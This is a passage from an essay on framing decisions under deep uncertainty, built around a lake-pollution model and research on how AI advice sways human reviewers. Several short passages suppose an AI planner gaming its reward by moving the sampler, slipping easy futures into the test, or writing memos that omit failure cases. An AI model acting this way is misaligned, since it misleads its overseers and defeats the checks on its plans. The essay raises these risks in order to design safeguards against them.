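The treatment moves the town from the first column to the second. In either future, though, the lake does equally well without it and the town keeps the 0.05, so the treatment looks like a waste of money. Doing nothing would have the better average, the better worst result and the lower regret.

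This mistake breaks a rule of decision theory, that the possible states of the world should not depend, causally or statistically, on what the decision maker does. Helgeson cites the rule as an example of the advice built into decision theory's models. For the lake, the modeller can split the removal rate into the natural rate and the amount the treatment adds. The town doesn't control how fast the untreated lake clears or how well the chemical works, so both belong in X, while the choice of whether to use the chemical belongs in L. The range for the treatment's effect should start at zero, and the simulation should let the effect disappear in any year, since a failure is most dangerous after the town has come to rely on the treatment.

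### Levers that act on the measurement

A lever can also change the pollution reading without changing the pollution. For instance, the planner might suggest sampling from a pier in a sheltered bay instead of from a boat in the middle of the lake. This is cheaper, but a clean stream enters the bay, and readings there are only 60 percent of the lake's average.

With a removal rate of 0.42, the point of no return is about 0.45. A plan that cuts emissions to 0.01 when the reading reaches 0.30 would work if the reading were accurate. But the reading at the pier doesn't reach 0.30 until the lake is at 0.50, which is too late.

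The lake equation can't represent this problem because it uses a single variable for the true state of the lake, the basis of the metrics, and the number used in the town's rules. If the planner supplies records from other lakes where readings fell by 40 percent after a similar change, a careless modeller could enter this as a 40 percent fall in pollution, and the plan would score better because it had made the town's information worse.

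The remedy is to give the model two variables. The metrics use the true pollution, and the town's rules can use only the reading. Simulating the move to the pier would then show the late alarm and the collapse.

If its developers reward the planner for low readings from the real lake, it can earn the same reward by moving the sampler as by cleaning the water. The people who take the samples should therefore answer to somebody other than the developers.

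Some levers that affect measurement are still worth allowing. A monthly test of whether the chemical still works doesn't remove any phosphorus, but it could reveal a failure before the town has emitted for another year. Proposals should state a lever's effect on the lake separately from its effect on the readings.

### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973) argue in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that nobody can fully describe a social policy problem before considering solutions, which implies that the reviewers can't avoid these gaps by writing a more complete frame at the start. They call such problems "wicked" and distinguish them from "tame" ones, such as a chess puzzle, which somebody can state in full before anyone tries to solve them. The information needed to describe a wicked problem depends on the solutions people have in mind. To write down everything relevant about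 the lake, the town would first have to think of every possible lever, because each raises its own questions. For example, the town only needs to know how trout respond to a chemical if somebody proposes adding it to the water.

Lindblom had argued that people work out their aims while choosing policies. Rittel and Webber's claim covers the facts and the model as well as the aims.

They also hold that a wicked problem has no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Every real attempt has lasting consequences, so a city can't build a motorway just to see how it works. Planners therefore need to consider solutions to understand the problem, but can't freely try them out.

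Simulation helps with this difficulty because the town can try a treatment in the model without harming any fish. But the question about fish comes from a person thinking about the proposal, and no number of simulation runs would have produced it. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* rightly claims only that models can help people find actions worth a closer look and make the trade-offs clearer.

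Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds, and argue that policy researchers already had better accounts of public problems before 1973. Sweeting (2024), in *Tame Problems, Wicked Possibilities*, keeps the distinction between tame and wicked but applies it to how people see and respond to a problem rather than to the problem itself.

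Sweeting's version fits the lake better than the original does. A town that chooses only a constant level of emissions has a fairly tame problem, with one lever and one equation. The problem becomes wicked if the town lets an AI planner propose anything at all. The reviewers can therefore partly control how wicked their problem is by limiting the kinds of lever they will consider in a round, though they may exclude the best lever.

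### Framing and choosing

Helgeson separates framing a decision from choosing among the options. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table, with the actions down the side and the possible states of the world along the top, and ask which row to pick. But someone has to draw up that table first, and Helgeson suggests that this step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

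Analysts using methods such as RDM put much more effort into the table and redraw it as new options appear. One of Helgeson's examples is a 2007 study of water supply in southern California by David Groves and Robert Lempert. They compared 24 strategies, including the plan that did best under the state's own projections, under 16 uncertain factors. They counted this base plan as failing wherever another strategy beat it by more than a set amount, then used software to look for a simple description of the failures.

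It found two clusters, defined by three of the 16 factors, that together contained 75 percent of the failures. In one, demand grew quickly and the region had too little water. In the other, demand grew slowly and the region had paid for supplies it didn't need.

A 25th strategy might beat the base plan in futures where none of the first 24 did, which would turn some of the base plan's successes into failures and move the cluster boundaries. The clusters also describe where one plan fails, so they may be a poor guide to another plan's weaknesses. On the treated lake, reviewers who remember that "the danger is a low natural removal rate" could overlook the danger of a closed factory that used to make the chemical.

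Helgeson recognises that organising the futures around one plan can bias the comparison. A possible defence is that, as people repeat the analysis, they see several versions of the problem, each organised around a different plan. This fits awkwardly with the usual view in decision theory, in which people settle on one description of the problem before they choose. It also raises the practical question of what to do when different descriptions recommend different plans.

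### Four versions of one river problem

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) show how much the description can matter. They studied the four largest reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, which generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Keeping the reservoirs fuller produces more power but leaves less room to catch a flood.

The researchers wrote four versions of the problem, with the same reservoirs and the same three goals. The versions differed mainly in how they turned the goals into numbers.

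| Version | Measure of flooding | Measure of power and farm water |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Average damage over 20 years, in the worst of 50 simulated periods | Average over 20 years, in the worst of the 50 periods |
| Worst 1 percent | Highest water level of the year, in about the tenth-worst of 1,000 simulated years | About the tenth-worst of the 1,000 years |
| Average | As in the worst 1 percent version | Average of the 1,000 years |
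| Average and stability | As in the worst 1 percent version | Average of the 1,000 years, plus how much power varies between years |

The last three versions also measured how long high water lasted. An optimiser searched for good operating rules under each version. The researchers then scored every set of rules on the metrics of all four versions, using both the original simulations and a new set 100 times as large.

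They had designed the worst-case version to be especially cautious about floods, as Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted. Its formula made damage rise very steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. Yet several of the resulting plans let a 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, overtop the city's dikes. The worst-case plans did well on electricity under every version's metrics, so the version meant to protect Hanoi had in effect favoured hydropower.

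The main cause was averaging flood damage over 20 years, which let dry years offset a disastrous one. A single flood that causes 20 units of damage has the same 20-year average as yearly floods that cause one unit each. Plans from the worst-1-percent version did protect the city from the 100-year flood, but they produced less electricity on average. Plans from the two versions based on averages performed better on flooding in the original simulations than in the new ones, so the optimiser had partly fitted them to the particular floods used in the optimisation.

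If the researchers had used only the worst-case version, its plans would have seemed acceptable. This is strong evidence for testing plans on rival metrics, since changing how the goals were calculated was enough to expose a capital city to flooding. However, the study didn't involve a new lever, and the same researchers wrote all four versions around the same three goals. A harm outside those goals, such as damage to the river's fish, could have gone undetected in all four.

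### How to reopen the frame

The reviewers need a way to include a new lever's effects in the test. The following procedure draws on these cases and on the earlier rule that the frame stays fixed for a round. Nobody has tried it in practice.

1. *Describe the lever.* The planner states how the lever works, whom it could harm, what it depends on, which uncertainties it would influence, and whether it affects any measurement. A local specialist and a separate AI system answer the same questions before seeing the planner's answers. Pei and colleagues suggest that language models can identify perspectives and factors that people would otherwise overlook.
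2. *Set the lever aside.* If any answer names a significant effect that the frame doesn't cover, plans that use the lever wait for the next round. One reviewer is enough to require this, and residents can ask a reviewer to do it. The planner can report an effect but cannot reopen the frame. If the effect also concerns the other plans, as a missing sediment term would, the vote on those plans waits too.
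3. *Amend the frame.* The modeller drafts the new entries, and the reviewers approve them as they would any change to the model. Existing entries stay unless the reviewers vote separately to remove them.
4. *Retest every plan.* This includes the current policy, rejected plans, and each new plan with its new lever removed. The software reports the results under the old frame and the new one, and looks again for the conditions in which each plan fails.
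5. *Stop.* The reviewers set a deadline for the decision before the first round. They can stop earlier if the latest amendment made no difference to which plans passed.

The town also needs triggers that apply after it adopts a plan for the third row of gaps, the unknowns that a lever brings with it. In Helgeson's account, Schiphol's planners could monitor emissions from aircraft using the airport and raise landing fees for dirtier planes if emissions grew by more than 10 percent. The lake town could decide in advance to reopen the frame if the chemical fails a test.

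Rescoring existing plans takes much less computing than searching for new ones. On the Red River, the search took 400,000 computing hours for the worst-case version and 1.7 million for the other three. A lake model is tiny by comparison, but a town with a larger model could rescore its existing plans first and run a new search only if the results changed.

For the treatment, the amended frame would include the possibility that the chemical fails in any year, and a metric for fish. The reviewers might require the lake to survive one more year of emissions after a failure, so that somebody has time to notice. The plan with emissions of 0.026 would not meet this requirement. With emissions of 0.025 the plan passes narrowly, and with 0.020 it passes comfortably. The plan with emissions of 0.003 and no treatment still passes. If nobody knows what the chemical does to fish, the town could try it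 in an enclosed part of the lake before the next round.

The list of levers will probably still be incomplete when the deadline arrives. Helgeson mentions the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestions for this situation, including choosing from the available options or postponing the decision while looking for more, perhaps with a temporary measure in place. The lake town could emit 0.003 while it tests the treatment.

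### Whether to freeze or open the frame

Freezing the frame prevents the planner from altering the test, but it does not make the test neutral. For example, two treatments might clean the lake equally well, but the cheaper one kills fish and the more expensive one is harmless. If the frame measures only income and pollution, the cheaper one will always score better, and freezing the frame keeps that bias in place.

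An open frame has the opposite weakness, since a new lever gives the planner another way to bring in easy futures. Suppose the reviewers test plans at removal rates of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, and require the lake to survive in at least half the futures tested. Under a plan to emit 0.02 without any treatment, the lake fails to survive in all three. The planner then proposes the treatment, and the modeller adds rates of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 to the test to represent its effect. The planner later withdraws the treatment as too expensive. If the new rates stay in the test, the lake survives in three futures out of six and the untreated plan passes, even though the lake hasn't changed.

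Splitting the removal rate into a natural part and a treatment part prevents this trick, because a plan without the treatment would face only the natural rates. The rule about waiting for the next round protects more generally, because a plan whose own lever reopens the frame can't pass in that round. The planner therefore can't use a new lever to rescue a failing plan in the same round. It could still propose a lever in one round to influence the next, so the reviewers' approval of each amendment still matters.

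This arrangement favours caution, and a reviewer who opposes the treatment could abuse it by always finding one more effect to study. Requiring a majority to extend the deadline limits this, but it also lets the majority cut short an inquiry into a harm that falls on somebody else. The anglers might reasonably want a guarantee that the town will measure the effect on fish before it treats the whole lake.

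How long the town can safely delay depends on the lake. With a removal rate of 0.30 and emissions of 0.01 a year, an initially clean lake takes more than fifteen years to reach the point of no return, so a few extra rounds do little harm. If the treatment fails once the town is relying on it and emitting 0.026 a year, the lake reaches that point in less than a year. No committee could reopen the frame, amend the model and retest the plans in that time, so the town would have to agree before the first dose to stop all emissions as soon as a test shows that the chemical no longer works.

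## When AI help shapes what reviewers decide

The safeguards so far rely on reviewers to approve the metrics, the ranges, the model and every change to the frame. But approving an entry takes much less work than writing one. A committee short of time could ask an AI system for ten metrics, cross out one and adopt the other nine. The committee would formally control M, but its only contribution would be removing one metric. Moon and Boudreaux's count of human votes would not show how little the committee had contributed.

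*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which AI can weaken people's ability to form accurate beliefs together. AI can persuade or manipulate people, and it can encourage *cognitive offloading*, in which they hand over thinking they used to do themselves. It can also create feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. In the lake town, a planner might learn which metrics the reviewers accepted last time and suggest similar ones, until nobody expects different ones.

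Most experiments on these effects concern essays, shopping, medical images or trivia. A set of workshops on the likely effects of new AI products comes closest to planning. Nobody has tested how AI help changes the metrics or ranges that people choose for a stress test, so applying these results to reviewers is an extrapolation.

### Suggested lists

In one online experiment, people wrote a short essay on how social media affects society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant, based on the old GPT-3 model, that suggested text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had told the assistant to take one side. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own sessions.

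If the assistant suggested a topic at least once, the odds of that topic appearing in the essay were 3.97 times as high. This would raise a 20 percent chance of appearing to about 50 percent. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text people typed themselves. One writer who disagreed with the assistant argued against its points, so the essay covered the assistant's topics anyway. Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not control which ideas the assistant showed them.

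These figures are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since the assistant responds to what a person has already written. The assistant was also deliberately one-sided. But an AI system could easily influence a committee in the same way. If its draft lists income, algae and tourism, the reviewers may spend the evening on how to measure tourism and never discuss the village downstream.

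What people read first also affects their opinions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four Amazon products. Some participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and then some of the reviews themselves, while others read the reviews first. Whichever came first anchored their opinion. Reviews could shift an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary could not shift one formed from reviews. People said the reviews helped them more, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

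Numbers can also anchor people, even experts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, but this time they could see an AI system's estimates. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own earlier ones.

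Researchers often measure this with the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a hydrologist would start the range for the removal rate at 0.35, an AI system suggests 0.39, and the hydrologist settles on 0.38. The weight of advice is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The most the town can safely emit across the range rises by half, from 0.0117 to 0.0176. The hydrologist may have been right to move, since AI estimates generally made the pathologists more accurate. But the reviewers should know that the 0.38 came mostly from the AI.

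### Explanations that favour one plan

AI can also change what people think about a topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered biased suggestions as people wrote about social issues. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence, and warnings before or after the task did not help. The same suggestions had less effect as static text, so people seem to have partly persuaded themselves by writing the assistant's points as their own. A reviewer who lets the planner complete sentences in a comment on its plan could be influenced in much the same way.

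Conversation with an AI can also be persuasive. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those whose chatbot was balanced.

People are often right to change their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about a mistaken belief each of them held on economic policy. The conversations partly corrected these beliefs. When people read beforehand that the model was biased against their party, the correction was 28 percent smaller. Telling reviewers that a planner gains from approval would therefore probably make them a little more careful, without cancelling the effect of a one-sided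 case.

Stopping the planner from chatting with reviewers may not reduce its influence much either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages tailored to the reader or delivered interactively were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. An ordinary memo could therefore persuade reviewers as much as a chatbot that knows each reviewer's worries.

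The content of the memo is easier to control. A planner could truthfully write that emissions of 0.02 earn twice as much as 0.01 and keep the lake healthy at a removal rate of 0.42, but leave out that the lake collapses if the rate is 0.38. Research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The reviewers could therefore require every explanation to name the futures in which the plan fails and a rival plan that does better in them, both of which are quick to look up in the simulation results.

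### Answers in place of "I don't know"

A reviewer who admits to not knowing the removal rate will ask for a wider range or a better measurement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI discourages such admissions. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

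| How people got AI advice | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| On request, using prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In another experiment without money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice less often and did somewhat better, but they still rarely declined.

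AI advice is usually much better than this, so we can't infer much about everyday use from the drop in accuracy. The effect on "I don't know" answers is more worrying for planning. Under deep uncertainty, there may be nobody who knows the answer, but a language model will usually give one anyway, with a range that is probably too narrow.

People also rely on AI more when they are less sure of their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 36 percent when they had the most. With only 27 participants, the exact figures could easily change, but the pattern suggests AI will influence the uncertainty ranges more than the metrics.

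Time pressure can make reviewers rely more on AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one in about 7 percent of cases after seeing the AI's estimate. Under a time limit, these switches were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the pathologists gave the AI more weight. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a participant in the planning workshops, who said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

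The deadline that stops reviewers from amending the frame forever can therefore make approval routine. If thirty AI-written entries remain in the last hour, the reviewers will probably approve most of them with little scrutiny. The town could cap the number of entries per meeting and leave the rest for the next round, though no study has tested such a cap.

### Losing the skill to set a frame

After several rounds of AI drafts, reviewers may no longer be able to write a frame themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* to show how a whole community could lose knowledge in this way. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how lakes recycle phosphorus, and local knowledge, such as how fast this lake clears. Someone who studies the local question also learns a little about the general one,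 and the whole community benefits from that general knowledge.

When an AI system answers the question at hand well, people have much less reason to study it themselves. They make better decisions at first, but they add less to the shared knowledge that AI systems also learn from. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, that knowledge eventually falls to zero, so more accurate AI can leave people worse off. Pooling more of what people learn always helps.

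This result is theoretical, and it is unclear how well it describes real communities. Acemoglu and colleagues cite declining activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as a sign that something similar has begun.

Evidence about individuals is also limited. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said they had stopped evaluating what AI gave them and that they turned to more AI when they got stuck. One said the AI had started changing so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track. These are the students' own accounts, not tests of their ability. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes more direct experiments, in which people who had done a simulated medical task with a biased AI system repeated its errors when they worked without it.

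A committee could likewise get used to frames that leave out fish, and keep leaving them out when it works alone. As a precaution, it could write every third frame without AI, but nobody has followed a planning committee long enough to know whether that is the right frequency.

### What a ban would cost

Bond and colleagues found that people overlook many of their own objectives when they work unaided, so banning AI help would bring back that older problem. Reviewers could still forget the village downstream, and it would be no better off than if AI had led them to overlook it.

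The closest evidence on this comes from workshops that Govers and colleagues ran. Ten teams, 54 people in all, listed the benefits and risks of a new AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Some considered a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donor kidneys. Some teams had an AI tool that gave hints on request, refined ideas and sorted them into groups.

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48 percent more entries than teams without it, and outside experts rated these entries as more plausible and more important, though no more original. The gain in risks alone was smaller, with teams using AI listing 96 and the others 80. For kidney allocation, which requires more specialised knowledge, they listed 46 risks against 42, and quality improved little. The risks people thought of themselves tended to concern the long term and the wider system, while the AI's mostly concerned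 what the product's model could do. With so few teams, a couple of talkative members could account for some of the difference, but the two kinds of risk suggest that people and AI miss different things.

Other studies also find benefits. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-powered brainstorming about new products produced slightly better ideas on average and far more of the very best ones, although the ideas varied less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes people who would have dismissed behaviour as harmless but took another look because an AI system had flagged it, and then recognised it as deceptive.

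The benefit of AI help depends on how people use it. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), groups of three had fewer ideas of their own when they used AI, and quality did not change significantly. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), writing sessions produced the most new ideas when the person and the AI built on each other's ideas, and the fewest when most ideas came from the AI. People who worked largely on their own did nearly as well as those who developed ideas jointly with the AI.

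AI can't replace the human list, either. In the *CritLens* case studies, the first AI-built set of criteria had a coverage rate below 60 percent. The town gains most when people do their own thinking first and AI then adds to the frame.

### Keeping the contributions apart

The precaution with the best evidence is for reviewers to write their own list before they see the AI's, as Simon and Siebert propose. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, AI summaries had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. Workshop participants also told Govers and colleagues that they wanted to come up with their own ideas first.

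Writing first only partly protects reviewers from the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their own answer 33 percent of the time. A reviewer could similarly drop a good metric because the AI's list doesn't include it. The town can reduce this risk by keeping every human entry unless a reviewer gives a written reason for removing it.

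A second precaution is to use a different AI system for the frame than for the plans, and to hide the plans from it so that it can't tailor the frame to them. No experiment has tested whether this separation produces better frames, and it does little to address blind spots that different models share.

Recording the source of each entry lets reviewers see how much of the frame is theirs. Software could label each entry as added by a person before seeing the AI's list, by a person afterwards, or by the AI. It should do so immediately, because people quickly come to regard AI text as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better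 than their own paragraph did.

No study shows that such labels improve decisions, but they make a useful test possible. The reviewers can rerun the plans using only the entries people wrote before seeing the AI's list. Suppose people first set the low end of the range for the removal rate at 0.35, and the AI persuaded the reviewers to raise it to 0.38. A plan with emissions of 0.015 passes under the new range and fails under the old one. The reviewers then know that the AI's suggestion decided the result, and can ask the hydrologist to defend the change.

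Finally, a second, blind group can set the ranges without seeing the plans, the first group's ranges or any AI suggestions. Somebody who knows that a plan fails below 0.39 may find reasons to start the range at 0.40, which a blind group can't do. If the first group chooses 0.38 to 0.46 and the blind group chooses 0.35 to 0.45, the town can test from 0.35 to 0.46. The gap between the groups doesn't measure the AI's influence, since two groups would differ anyway. The anchoring experiments support the idea indirectly, but nobody has tried it on a planning problem. This method also needs a second set of knowledgeable people, whom a small town may not have.

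### Warning signs

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, which is accepting incorrect AI advice, from *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice. The town should watch for both. The measures below are easy to collect if software records each entry and its source.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Figures for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies most of the frame | Share of adopted entries that no person had listed beforehand | Under 25 percent of ideas came directly from AI in Govers and colleagues' workshops |
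| Reviewers stop objecting | Share of AI suggestions that they reject or amend, round by round | None for planning |
| Ranges move towards the AI's | Average weight of advice | Rosbach and colleagues cite about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors using AI |
| Nobody admits ignorance | Share of questions on which reviewers say "I don't know", before and after AI advice | A fall from 44 to 3 percent in one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments |
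| Approval becomes routine | Minutes spent on each entry | None for planning |
| Skill declines | Number of important entries missing from frames written without AI | None for planning |

None of these figures is a safe limit. A high weight of advice is reasonable if the AI system is better informed than the reviewers. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for honest and independent advice, so an average well above that should be explained. The first measure also misses the indirect influence that Bhat and colleagues found in text people had typed themselves, so the software should label human entries made before the AI's list separately from those made after it.

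The rejection rate is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an independent tester hides five deliberately bad entries among fifteen sound ones, such as a range that starts at 0.42 with no evidence behind it. One committee rejects four of the bad entries. Another rejects four sound entries and accepts every bad one. Both have a rejection rate of 20 percent, although only the first is paying attention. The reviewers should agree to such tests in advance, and the tester must remove the bad entries before any plan runs.

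The reviewers should also decide beforehand how they will respond to a warning. For instance, if the weight of advice on the removal rate averages 0.75, they could have a hydrologist who has not seen the AI's figures set the range again from the measurements. They could then run every plan under both ranges. If the same plans pass, they can vote; otherwise, they would settle the range first.
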